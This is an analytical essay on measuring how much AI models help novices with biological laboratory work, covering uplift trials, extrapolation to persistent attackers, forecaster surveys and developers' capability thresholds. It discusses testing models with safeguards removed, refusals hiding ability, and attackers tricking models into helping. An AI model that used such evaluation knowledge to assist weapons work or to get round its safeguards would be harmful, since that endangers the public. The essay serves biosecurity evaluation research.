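| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields) | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model), 10.7% (average model) |

The first two figures for models alone seem to be those of the best model on each test. This makes the comparison harsher on participants than it looks, because researchers can pick the best model once they have the scores, while participants had no answer key. About half of the participants expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. A novice who picked a model at random would, on average, get the average model's score, which is almost exactly what the novices scored on the pathogen test.

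Still, a gap of 24 points on the molecular biology test is large. It can't be due to a lack of clever prompting, because Zhang and colleagues gave the models each question with a standard instruction to choose the correct answers. A novice could have done the same by pasting the question into a good model and copying the reply, but the novices seem to have lacked a reason to trust the model's answer.

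Novices probably lost many points by doubting the model, because the molecular biology test gave no credit for a nearly correct selection of statements. If a list has six statements and a novice reverses one in ten of the model's choices at random, a correct selection survives 53% of the time (0.9^6). A model that is right on 49% of questions would then leave the novice with about 26%, plus a few points for mistakes they happened to fix. The real novices scored 25%. Other behaviour could produce the same score, but occasional misplaced doubt could be enough to halve the model's score.

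The result on Humanity's Last Exam goes the other way, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model helps more on open-ended questions. This evidence is weak because the test had only 18 questions, so the novices' score of 27.8% would fit five correct answers. Zhang and colleagues also stopped the test early because a few participants had found some of the questions posted in full online. If two of the five correct answers came from such pages, the novices would have scored 17% without them, below the best model.

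On the long virology task, participants in the AI arm also outscored the average model. But two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts and received zeros for them, so the average doesn't measure the models' knowledge.

Scale AI concludes in its summary of the study that risk depends significantly on how well people work with a model, not only on the model's capability. The table supports this for written questions. The results also mean that a study of novices can understate how much a model would help somebody who simply copies its answers.

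### When it pays to defer to the model

Zhang and colleagues report that novices who deferred more to the models scored better. They didn't assign people to defer, so part of this link may have another cause. For example, people may accept an answer more readily when it is clear and well argued, and such answers may be right more often.

The link is still plausible. Suppose a novice working alone gets 10% of questions right. Replacing the model's answer with their own helps only on questions where the model is right less than 10% of the time, and recognising those questions takes knowledge the novice lacks. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled experiments from many fields and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

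Accepting every answer from a model would lower a specialist's chance of success much more than a beginner's. In the invented project from the discussion of scientific training, ten decisions must all be right and the model is right 80% of the time. Somebody who accepts every answer finishes 11% of the time (0.8^10). The beginner, who notices one error in ten, finishes 12% of the time, and the specialist finishes 75% of the time. This may be why Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge Claude Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, while Zhang's novices did better by trusting the models.

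The 11% also shows the risk of deferring to a model. If the model is right 80% of the time, a person who copies every answer scores 80% on a test but nearly always fails at a project in which those answers depend on one another. Zhang and colleagues scored each written question separately, so their data show the benefit of deferring much better than the risk.

Experiments can expose some of the errors that a novice would miss. Participants in the Active Site trial could send their DNA for sequencing and learn within 24 hours whether it was correct. A novice who reports such a result to the model and trusts its advice can correct a mistake they had not noticed. This works badly when tests are slow, when results are ambiguous, or when people ignore the results, as Aum Shinrikyo did when its product had no effect on mice.

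Deferring to a model would also become riskier if companies changed how models respond to dangerous questions. Zhang and colleagues argue that plausible but wrong answers would deter attackers better than refusals, because people recognise a refusal and look for another route. Attackers who copied every answer would be the easiest to mislead. A trial with unfiltered models would then overstate uplift most for people who defer in this way, who are also the people who score best on tests.

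### Unskilled users or misleading benchmarks

The models in the Active Site trial did very well on biology benchmarks but did not significantly raise the share of novices who completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. Participants may have lacked the skill to get the models' best help, in which case the trial understates what novices who are better at using the models could do. Or the benchmarks may overstate how useful a model is to an untrained person in a laboratory.

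Benchmarks could mislead about how much models help novices. Experts write the questions in technical language, so a model receives a more precise description of the problem than a novice could write. A question may also come with a list of possible answers, while a novice at the bench has to notice that something is wrong before they can ask about it. Hong and colleagues also suggest that some skills, such as sterile technique and recognizing healthy cells, are harder to learn from text than from a demonstration, which fits the participants' preference for YouTube.

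However, demonstration does not seem to have been the main problem, because the models should then have helped least with growing cells. The AI arm led by 14 percentage points on that task and trailed by 3 on assembling DNA. According to Hong and colleagues, participants had little trouble getting step-by-step instructions for growing cells but struggled with the DNA task, where the models had to analyse sequences and recommend fragments and chemicals.

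Choosing the materials for the DNA task is close to what benchmarks test. Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their scores on benchmarks that included DNA assembly problems, yet the AI arm asked for the correct materials at about the same rate as the control arm. This shortfall appeared before the task required any manual skill. Either the novices described the problem badly, or the models were worse at an open-ended version of it than at exam questions.

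There is good evidence that novices don't use all of a model's ability when answering written questions. For laboratory work, the evidence doesn't show how much of the weak result was due to participants' lack of skill with the models. The data on earlier experience and heavy use give some reason to doubt that this was the whole explanation, but those data come from the cell-growing task, where participants seem to have got useful answers anyway. Skill in prompting may have mattered more on the DNA task, where only 26 people across both arms succeeded.

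### Studies that could separate the two

A third arm would help, in which participants had the same models as the AI arm plus support from an expert at prompting them. If this arm did much better than the ordinary AI arm, the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. If it did no better, the models probably could not have helped much more. The helper should have no training in biology, because otherwise the arm would also measure the value of a biologist's advice.

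The closest precedent is RAND's black cell, a team of three experienced language model users who scored far higher than the corresponding red cells that had chatbots. This hints that skill with models matters, but the three may simply have been good planners.

A third arm would be expensive. If expert support raised completion of the core tasks from 5% to 15%, researchers would need about 140 people in each of the two AI arms for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With a control arm of the same size, the trial would have about 420 participants, nearly three times as many as Active Site's trial.

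It would take less work to study the conversations researchers already have. An expert could reword the questions that got participants wrong answers, ask the same models, and have biologists grade the replies without knowing who had asked. If the expert gets a correct answer, the participant's question was probably at fault, but if the expert gets the same wrong answer, the model probably was. The DNA task suits this well because its materials are harmless and the right answers are known. This would still take time, and METR lists finding the bad advice in hundreds of pages of conversation among the challenges for future trials. Companies also withdraw old models, so researchers would have to make the comparison soon after a trial ends.

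Some researchers outside biology already try to measure separately what the model contributes, what the software around it contributes, and how much is gained when a person works with the system. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* does this for a test of whether AI systems can reproduce the results of scientific code. Biological studies mostly report one figure for all three.

A simpler addition would be to score the model alone on each task it can attempt without physical work, such as choosing materials from the inventory. If the model nearly always chooses correctly and novices using it don't, the difference directly measures how much of the model's potential help the novices didn't get.

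### Newer models and more practised users

Much of what participants learned in 2024 is less useful now. Researchers taught them to ask for step-by-step reasoning, which many newer models do without being asked. As of late 2026, leading models can also plan a task, search the web, run code and check some of their own work from a short instruction. Participants in Zhang's study had an early version of this in Gemini Deep Research, a web research tool, but they used it on only 37.5% of the tasks in the AI arm, and the researchers limited them to one request an hour.

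If models need less steering, the difference between novice and expert prompters should shrink, and a study's result should depend less on who took part. Anthropic's virus protocol trial weakly supports this. Biologists using Claude Mythos Preview made about as many critical errors as the model did alone, whereas Zhang and colleagues found a large gap between people using models and models alone on the molecular biology test. But the biologists all had doctoral-level training, and the model made only five attempts on its own.

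Novices may still get little from a newer model. Most novices in the Beam test scored zero, although all had a model released in 2026. The comparison included no expert prompter, so we can't tell whether the novices prompted badly or the task was beyond the models.

Some of what a user contributes will be harder to replace. A model has no information about a dish of cells unless somebody photographs it, or about a skipped step unless the participant mentions it. Better tools could reduce this dependence too. Hong and colleagues point to specialised biology systems such as Biomni Lab, which they say make far fewer errors in sequence analysis, and to augmented reality that could guide people as they work. The first would help with the DNA task, where the models' advice was often wrong, and the second with the manual skills that people preferred to learn from videos.

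A Pew Research Center survey that Hong and colleagues cite found that 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT by June 2025, about double the share in 2023. Study participants and would-be attackers will probably both have more practice with AI models now than in 2024. But writing emails with a chatbot every day may do little to prepare someone to check a laboratory protocol.

Asking participants how often they use AI does not measure how well they use it. Before assigning participants to groups, researchers could give them a short, harmless problem to solve with a model and score how well they do. They could then estimate uplift separately for skilled and less skilled users, and readers could give more weight to the group that better matches the attacker they have in mind.

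## Estimating what a longer effort would achieve

Reweighting can't estimate what a six-month effort would achieve, because no participant worked on a task for that long. Any estimate requires an assumption about how short efforts add up to a long one. Depending on that assumption, the same short study can imply almost no uplift or a large uplift for a persistent attacker.

### Trying again after a failure

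The simplest assumption is that every attempt is a fresh roll of the dice. Each attempt succeeds with chance p, and after each failure the person gives up with chance q. Let S be the chance that they succeed eventually. Either the first attempt works, or it fails and the person carries on, which puts them back where they started:

S = p + (1 − p) × (1 − q) × S

Solving for S gives

S = p / (p + q − pq)

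In the table, AI raises the chance of success on each attempt from 5% to 7%.

| Chance of quitting after a failure | Eventual success without AI | Eventual success with AI | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (one attempt only) | 5.0% | 7.0% | 2.0 points | 1.40 |
| 50% | 9.5% | 13.1% | 3.6 points | 1.37 |
| 10% | 34.5% | 42.9% | 8.5 points | 1.25 |
| 1% | 84.0% | 88.3% | 4.2 points | 1.05 |

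The risk ratio shrinks towards 1 as people become more persistent, because most of them would succeed without AI too. The percentage-point difference in success rates grows at first and then shrinks. So neither figure from a study of single attempts applies to people who keep trying.

The odds ratio does carry over to a longer effort if q is the same in both arms. Under this formula, the odds of eventual success equal the odds of success on a single attempt divided by q, so q cancels out and the odds ratio is 1.43 in every row.

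For somebody who never gives up, AI changes only how long success takes. They need about 14 attempts on average with AI and 20 without it, or about 29 weeks instead of 40 if each attempt takes two weeks.

The warm-up task in the Active Site trial shows roughly this pattern. Hong and colleagues report a median of five attempts with AI and eight without, but the final success rates were nearly equal. On the three hardest tasks the median was two attempts in both arms, so the trial provides little evidence on what people achieve after ten or twenty failures.

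The quitting chance, q, includes the chance that an arrest or a lack of money ends the effort, as well as the chance that the person gives up. AI could lower it, for example by suggesting what to try next or by making attempts quicker, so that the police have less time to intervene. Halving q doubles the odds of eventual success. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, a person who quits after one failure in ten succeeds 34.5% of the time, and a person who quits after one in twenty succeeds 51% of the time. A trial that pays people to attend can't measure uplift from reduced quitting, because the pay keeps participants in both arms attending.

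### Learning between attempts, and errors that people can't see

People learn from failures, so their chance of success can change from one attempt to the next. Suppose that each participant in both arms has a 5% chance of success on the first attempt, and that one person in ten quits after each failure. Suppose also that the control arm never improves, while a model helps the AI arm work out what went wrong, so that each failure adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success on the next attempt. Eventually 66% of the AI arm would succeed, compared with 34.5% of the control arm. A study that allowed only one attempt would have found no uplift.

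Learning can also favour the control arm. People who copy a model's answers might have a 7% chance of success on every attempt, however often they fail, while people who have to read and understand a method might start at 5% and gain one percentage point with each failure. If both groups have the same chance of quitting, 49% of the control arm eventually succeed, compared with 43% of the AI arm. No published study shows which case is closer to the truth, because none has followed people through many attempts at a hard task.

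The formula fails in a different way when people can't detect their errors. Suppose the 5% success rate on first attempts is an average over two groups. One person in ten understands the method and succeeds half the time, while the other nine repeat a mistake they don't notice. If people have a 1% chance of quitting after each failure, the formula predicts that 84% will eventually succeed, but only 9.9% would, because more attempts don't help the other nine. If AI raises the share who understand the method to 14%, first attempts succeed 7% of the time and eventual success is 13.9%. The risk ratio then stays at 1.4 however persistent people are.

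The effect of persistence on the risk ratio depends on why attempts fail. If they fail through bad luck, AI mainly saves a determined attacker time. If they fail because of an error the attacker can't see, a model that points out the error could help as much after a year as on the first day. Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme, which failed for years despite being well funded, looks more like the second case.

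The Los Alamos pilot contains a small example. Romero-Severson and colleagues checked participants' progress each day, mainly by whether the bacteria had grown, and tested for the protein at the end. One person in each arm passed every daily check, but the final test found none of the protein in their samples. Neither could have discovered this by looking at their bacteria. The usual first-attempt result is based on the daily checks and counts one success without AI and three with it. If only confirmed protein counts, there was one success without AI and two with it on the first attempt, and two without AI and three with it after both attempts.

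The second attempts in that pilot also differed from the first. Participants had received advice from an expert, and two people in the control arm resumed on the second day because their first day's work had succeeded. An attacker could often also keep whatever worked and repeat only the rest, but the formula assumes that every attempt starts from the beginning.

### How many participants stand in for one persistent attacker

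Romero-Severson and colleagues propose an AI arm of about 1/q people who each try once. This sample-size rule is another way of extrapolating from short attempts. When q is 1%, the arm has the 100 people mentioned earlier, who together have a 63% chance of producing at least one event that happens in 1% of attempts.

The chance is nearly 63% for any small q, as long as the event happens with frequency q. For a 95% chance, researchers need about three times as many people, or 299 when q is 1%.

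The rule uses the same number for the frequency of success and the chance of quitting, although the first depends on the model and the task and the second depends on the attacker. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a study of 100 people has a 9.5% chance of including a success. According to the formula, the persistent attacker has a 9.1% chance of eventually succeeding.

This near match suggests a better justification for the rule, which is that the chance of seeing a success in the study is roughly the chance that one such attacker succeeds. But that holds only if 100 different people resemble one person trying 100 times. The justification also considers only one attacker, and when there are many, even very rare successes matter.

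The rule gives odd results at the extremes. For an attacker with a 50% chance of quitting after each failure, it requires only two participants. Active Site's AI arm of 77 people would be large enough for a very persistent attacker, with a 1.3% chance of quitting after each failure. But a sample large enough to include a success can be far too small to show that AI caused it. The trial's results were consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

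### Multiplying steps together

Researchers can divide a project into steps, measure uplift on each, and multiply the results instead of repeating whole attempts. If a project has four steps and people complete each step half the time, 6.3% finish the project (0.5^4). If AI raises the chance on each step to 60%, 13.0% finish. A risk ratio of 1.2 on each step becomes 2.1 for the project.

Step results are easier to measure because more people succeed at a single step, but the multiplication assumes that people get one try at each. If they can tell that a step has failed and repeat only that step, the persistence formula applies to each step separately:

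| Chance of quitting after a failed step | 50% per try | 60% per try | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.3% | 13.0% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 19.8% | 31.6% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 68.3% | 77.2% | 1.1 |
| 1% | 96.1% | 97.4% | 1.0 |

A small advantage at each step grows over a task with many steps, but shrinks if the attacker can retry failed steps. An estimate that includes only one of these effects can be badly wrong for an attacker who has many steps to complete and many months to work on them.

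Multiplying also assumes that success at one step is independent of success at the next. If the same able people pass every step, 50% of one arm and 60% of the other finish the whole chain, and the ratio stays at 1.2.

The Active Site trial provides a test of this assumption. Active Site explains the low completion rate by saying that the chance of finishing all three core tasks is the product of the chances for each task. That is true only if the chance for each later task is calculated among people who passed the earlier ones. Multiplying the overall success rates for growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus gives 1.2% for the control arm, or about one person, and 2.0% for the AI arm, or one or two people. Five people in the control arm and four in the AI arm actually finished.

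Some of this gap arises because participants had to grow cells before they could attempt the virus task. Multiplying only the DNA and virus rates avoids this problem but still predicts about two people in each arm, well below the actual numbers. Evidently, the same people tended to succeed at both tasks. Someone who had only the separate task results and multiplied all three rates would have underestimated completion in both arms and predicted a risk ratio of 1.6, but the trial observed 0.79.

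Gupta and colleagues avoid the multiplication by having experts estimate the chance that a complete written plan would lead to an attack, separately from the chance that each part would succeed. This method doesn't assume that the steps are independent, but it relies on a judgement that nobody can check.

Part of their study is also relevant to people who have already begun work. One group planned without a model on the first day and revised the plan with a model on the second, which resembles an attacker who gains access to a better model partway through. However, no group revised its plan without a model on the second day, so any improvement could come from the model, the extra day of work, or both.

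### What Active Site's statistical models can extrapolate

Hong and colleagues' main combined analysis is a Bayesian model of all five tasks, which starts from loose assumptions about plausible effects and updates them with the data. Difficulty and the effect of AI can vary by task, but the model pulls the estimates for different tasks towards one another, so the estimates for tasks with few successes rely partly on results from the others. The model also includes a general skill level for each participant.

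Hong and colleagues then used the model to predict the effect on a new task of the same general kind. This is the source of the 1.4-fold estimate mentioned earlier. More exactly, the risk ratio is 1.42, with a 95% chance that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 and an 85.5% chance that it exceeds 1. For completing the three core tasks, the estimate is 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. (The upper limit of 2.62 also appears in the simpler analysis of the core tasks, but that is a coincidence.)

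The statistical model can support a prediction for another laboratory task if similar novices attempt it under similar conditions with AI models from mid-2025. Even that prediction would be weakly supported, because five tasks show little about how much the effect varies between tasks. The statistical model has no term for a longer deadline or for what people learn after the eighth week. It would also be wrong to assume that each step of a project has an effect of 1.42 and multiply the effects together. For three steps, this would give a ratio of 2.9, more than twice the model's estimate for completing the three core tasks.

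Hong and colleagues tested how well each version of the model predicted results that were not used to fit it. The versions with a skill level for each participant did much better than those with only task effects (a score of −309 against −363, where higher is better). Some of this improvement may come from the rule that people had to grow cells before producing the virus. But it agrees with the count above, in which the same people tended to succeed at more than one task. Both are reasons to doubt extrapolations from a formula that gives every person the same chance on every attempt.

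To examine partial progress more closely, Hong and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of the four main tasks, using the furthest step each participant reached. Each model estimates an odds ratio for getting further with AI than without it. The probability that AI helped ranged from 81% to 96% across the tasks.

This model can show that AI helped people get further within eight weeks, and people who got further might finish sooner if the trial continued. But its single odds ratio assumes that AI improves the odds of getting past every step by the same factor, so an early lead must continue to the end. In the DNA task, the AI arm led at every step except the last, where it fell behind. If the model predicted that the lead would last beyond eight weeks, that prediction would come from its assumption rather than from data.

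### Asking forecasters

Another approach is to ask people who can weigh all these considerations informally. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the Active Site trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare their predictions with the result:

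| Group | Control arm | AI arm | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents (median) | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the other two groups. Parry and colleagues conclude that superforecasters did best and virologists worst, although the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The ranking also depends on the measure. Virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but the ratio between their median predictions for the two arms was the smallest of the three groups' and close to the 1.32 in Hong and colleagues' combined analysis. The virologists may have expected laboratory work to be easier for beginners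 than it is, which would leave less room for AI to help.

All three groups predicted that AI would help. The full sample predicted a 15-point gain, which is outside the trial's 95% confidence interval for the difference (−9.9 to 6.9 points). The groups were predicting the result of an experiment with a known design and a deadline only weeks or months away. Predictions about what attackers would achieve over years should be less accurate.

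Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it.

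They also considered a future trial in which 25% of the AI arm and 5% of the control arm complete the core tasks. With this fivefold uplift, the median risk of an outbreak slightly more than doubled, to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%.

These answers fit a simple model in which a third of the outbreak risk comes from people like the trial's novices and grows in proportion to their success rate, while the rest stays the same. A fivefold increase in their success rate then gives a risk of 0.7%, and a tenfold increase gives 1.2%. The other two thirds would have to come from trained people, governments and accidents, since "human-caused" in this survey includes accidental leaks. A third is a large share for novices, given how few of the people who have used a biological agent were untrained. Respondents may instead have taken uplift among novices as a sign that AI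 would help trained people too.

Nobody can check the outbreak forecasts soon enough to be useful. A year without an outbreak is 99.7% likely if the risk is 0.3% and 99.3% likely if it is 0.7%, so 2028 will almost certainly end without showing which estimate was closer. The forecasts are best read as a record of how much informed people think novice laboratory skill matters. That helps in deciding whether to run another trial, but it isn't independent evidence about attackers.

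Agreement among forecasters is little reassurance either. An earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 general forecasters about a similar outbreak. The median expert also put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The spread of opinions narrowed considerably in Parry and colleagues' second survey, but respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's result, and people often move towards the group whether or not it is right.

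Most survey respondents thought that success at the core tasks over eight weeks would correlate strongly with success at building a complete virus over several months. This informed guess supports using short trials as a guide to longer efforts, but it doesn't show how much uplift would grow or shrink in the extra months.

Respondents also expected little from newer models. They predicted that 7% of the AI arm would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They had just overestimated one result and may have overcorrected. Parry and colleagues note that AI progress on benchmarks has outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations.

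### Longer and rolling trials

The direct alternative is to let people work for longer. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR. That is about $12,400 per participant. If every cost grew with the length of the trial, a six-month version would cost about $6 million. It would probably cost less, since METR says most costs are fixed. METR compares the trial's cost with that of two biology benchmarks, which it estimates at $0.4 million and $2.9 million. It argues that the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can run such trials well.

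METR proposes running trials about every six months. Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too little time for a trial, so they would test each model on benchmarks and use the trials to check whether the benchmarks were still informative. METR accepts this only where a company could tighten a model's safeguards after release, so it would not work for a model that anybody can download and keep.

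When policymakers need constant evidence, METR suggests a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models come out. This would keep the results current, but if each participant stayed for eight weeks, measuring what people achieve in a longer effort would still require keeping the same participants for longer.

A rolling trial could do both. Suppose 20 people join every month, half of them at random with AI, and each stays for six months. In June, researchers could measure the value of five months' practice by comparing people who started in January with people who had just arrived, since both groups would be using June's models. They could measure the value of better models by comparing January's newcomers with June's newcomers. They could not separate these effects in a single group that started together, because participants would gain experience while the models improved.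 After the first few months the laboratory would hold 120 people, fewer than the 153 that Active Site handled in two daily shifts.

Longer trials would also have more statistical power if more participants succeeded, since the Active Site trial's main weakness was that too few did. But more participants would drop out, and the assumption behind Kaplan–Meier curves, that people who leave would have done about as well as those who stay, is less plausible when the leavers have failed for four months. Recruitment would change because students who are free all summer have classes in the autumn. Researchers would also have to keep the control arm away from chatbots for half a year.

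Results from a longer trial would arrive late. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, and companies released four new frontier models during the trial. With the same six-month delay before publication, the results of a six-month trial would cover models that were about a year old.

Romero-Severson and colleagues think that nobody can run such experiments for every new model. They suggest one or more large trials, perhaps run by a consortium, to find exactly where a model helps people. Researchers could then turn those points into video, audio and text questions and test each new model on them. This assumes that new models help and mislead people at the same points as old ones. There is reason to doubt that, because the red-button problem seemed to disappear with a different model.

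Some developers have begun their own laboratory trials. The *Beam Model Technical Report* states that Reflection, the company behind Beam, is in the early stages of trials for more capable models, but it gives no duration. Active Site intends to repeat its study and sees room to extend the method to chemical synthesis and to participants with other skill levels, such as doctoral students. Neither organization has announced a trial long enough to show how many of the participants still failing in the eighth week would have succeeded by the thirtieth.

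## How developers and institutes allow for the difference

Companies can't wait for a thirty-week trial before each release, so they judge a new model against thresholds written in advance, some of which describe an attacker.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two thresholds. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" to obtain and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon. It crosses the second, CB-2, if a well-resourced team could use it to develop a new weapon without recruiting "one of a small number of world-leading specialists".

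Active Site's participants had roughly the education given in the first description, though most had not finished their degrees. But the definition doesn't cover how long the attackers would work or how many failures they would tolerate. A model that adds little in eight weeks could fall on either side of the threshold, depending on what the assessor assumes about the rest of the year.

The second threshold once concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification, but it affects who the testers should be. Researchers could test for the old threshold by comparing how a team of experts did with and without the model. They now also need to know how the team would do with a world-leading specialist instead of the model.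 A model that saved an expert team months of work might have crossed the old threshold without crossing the new one.

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable routes to severe harm, then defines a threshold as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to contribute to them. For the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, staff chose scenarios using published literature, case studies, surveys of experts and their own judgement. They call the resulting estimates of harm highly uncertain because there is little historical or empirical data. This method can account for an attacker with months to spare, but its accuracy depends on how well the experts can guess what those months would add.

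### Fewer human testers

Most developers now test the model without a human user. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial only for Anthropic. OpenAI and Meta had published trials of older models in 2024. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed.

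OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological and chemical tests and, judging by their titles, all eight test the model itself. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes new tests that OpenAI added for GPT-6.2. In one, the model predicts which hypotheses 21 unpublished experiments will support. In another, it invents methods for computational biology, and in a third, it works through a simulated laboratory procedure with harmless organisms.

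Testing a model without participants avoids the problem of unrepresentative participants, but someone still has to judge what a person could do with the model's ability. The Active Site trial showed that this is hard to infer from benchmarks.

Anthropic still uses human testers. For Claude Mythos 5.1, it paired PhD biologists with experts in using language models. The pairs had 16 hours for the plant disease exercise, which stood in for the design of a new weapon. The pairing corrects for skill, because the biologists did not have to learn how to get good answers from the model, but the exercise doesn't correct for time. The CB-2 definition includes checking that a design works, which nobody can do in 16 hours at a desk.

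Anthropic's specialists in chemical and biological defence also rated the attack scenarios they had developed with the model. The top feasibility score means that a "motivated expert could execute without significant modifications", so the raters had to imagine the motivation that the testers lacked. This method takes few resources, but the ratings depend on how well the raters understand determined attackers.

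The ratings also varied between experts. Two chemistry experts thought the model was about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third scored it 0, meaning no more useful than textbooks or a simple web search. Three raters are too few to tell whether the third was unlucky, asked poor questions or noticed errors that the others missed.

Some of Anthropic's reasons for placing the model below CB-2 should hold for real attackers better than others do. Both experts and generalists found that the model rarely produced new ideas and kept returning to the same design however they prompted it. If so, a more skilled user wouldn't get much further. The model also makes mistakes that only an expert would catch, but this matters less the longer an attacker works, because experiments expose some of them.

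### Setting the alarm early

A developer can also leave a margin by acting before a model reaches the level of concern. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Google tests for a threshold called CBRN Uplift Level 1 and has a lower alert threshold that gives early warning.

A margin covers differences in time, motivation and skill only if it is at least as large as their combined effect. If an uplift of 20 percentage points would be dangerous and a company sets its alarm at 10, the margin is enough as long as attackers gain no more than twice as much as participants. But if the task is too long for any participant to finish, the trial will show no uplift and the alarm will not go off, even if the model would help an attacker who had more time. Margins therefore work better for test scores, which usually rise gradually from one model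 to the next, than for trials in which nearly everybody fails.

Nobody has measured how much more attackers would gain than participants, so companies have no experimental basis for the size of the margin.

### Testing without refusals

Developers often test a version of the model trained to refuse less, or not at all. Anthropic's testers generally used an early "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, which still refused occasionally. Anthropic suspects that this version may be worse at judging its own plans, and so slightly less useful than the final model might be to an attacker who tricked it into helping.

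OpenAI uses a calculation as well. Its biology model GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer requests, and only approved organisations can use it. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) gives the results of a test of risky biological knowledge:

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
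|---|---|---|
| Questions refused | 29.2% | 9.4% |
| Score, with no credit for refusals | 63.3% | 78.3% |

Since the weights are the same, refusals seem to have hidden at least 15 points of Astra's ability. To allow for the remaining refusals, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts each one as a correct answer. This raises GPT-Rosalind-6's score to 85.0%, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability, the level below Critical.

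This method probably overstates ability a little. GPT-Rosalind-6 answered about 20 percentage points more of the questions than Astra and scored 15 points higher, so it got roughly three quarters of the additional questions right. This fraction is approximate because the scores use the most common answer in 32 attempts. Overstating ability is the safer error, but the calculation allows only for refusals, not for what an attacker still has to do with the answers.

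### Treating an unclear result as a warning

When the evidence is unclear, companies often act as though a model had crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift for people with basic scientific backgrounds. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI similarly describes "treating" three models as High capability in biology and chemistry.

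If a company will add strong safeguards whatever a trial of students finds, it doesn't need to know how closely the students resemble terrorists. Anthropic, for example, may spend less time assessing whether a model has crossed a threshold once the safeguards for that threshold are in place, and it may skip uplift trials for models that are not its most capable.

With this approach, nobody learns how large the risk is. That matters if an attacker gets past the safeguards, and Anthropic calls the remaining risk of catastrophe low but not negligible. The approach also requires safeguards that the company can enforce, which it can't do for a model that anybody can download. The same safeguards block some scientists' legitimate research.

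Readers can also mistake the precaution for a finding. In the summary of its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities. But in the detailed part, Anthropic finds it hard to tell with full confidence whether the model passes the threshold, and says it has "conservatively treated" earlier, less capable models as though they did.

Anthropic handles doubt about the second threshold, CB-2, differently. It takes some of the precautions even when it places a model below the threshold. In June, its *Claude Fable 5* card placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 as well, but kept the additional biology restrictions it had introduced for Mythos 5.

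### Reporting who took part

Outsiders can judge these decisions only if they know who the testers were. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the proposed reporting standard, is the most detailed attempt to make developers disclose this. It was developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks and gives only preliminary guidance on human uplift studies, in an appendix, but much of its checklist also suits those studies.

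Under the standard, a developer that compares a model with people should describe who those people were, how it recruited them, how well they did and how it got them to do their best. It should also name the threat model and state in advance which results would establish or rule out a dangerous capability. If publishing a detail would be dangerous, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead.

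Nobody appears to have published scores for the 2026 system cards against this checklist. The table applies some of the checklist's questions to the human exercises for Mythos 5.1.

| Question | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|
| Which threat is the test about? | Definitions of both thresholds |
| Which results would settle the matter? | Notable scores for automated tests, but no cut-off for the expert ratings |
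| Who were the people? | Their fields, and degrees for some of them |
| How did Anthropic recruit them? | Not stated for the specialists |
| How long did they work? | 16 hours on plant disease; not stated for the attack scenarios |
| What encouraged them to do their best? | Not stated |
| Which safeguards were active? | Mostly none, in an early version of the model |

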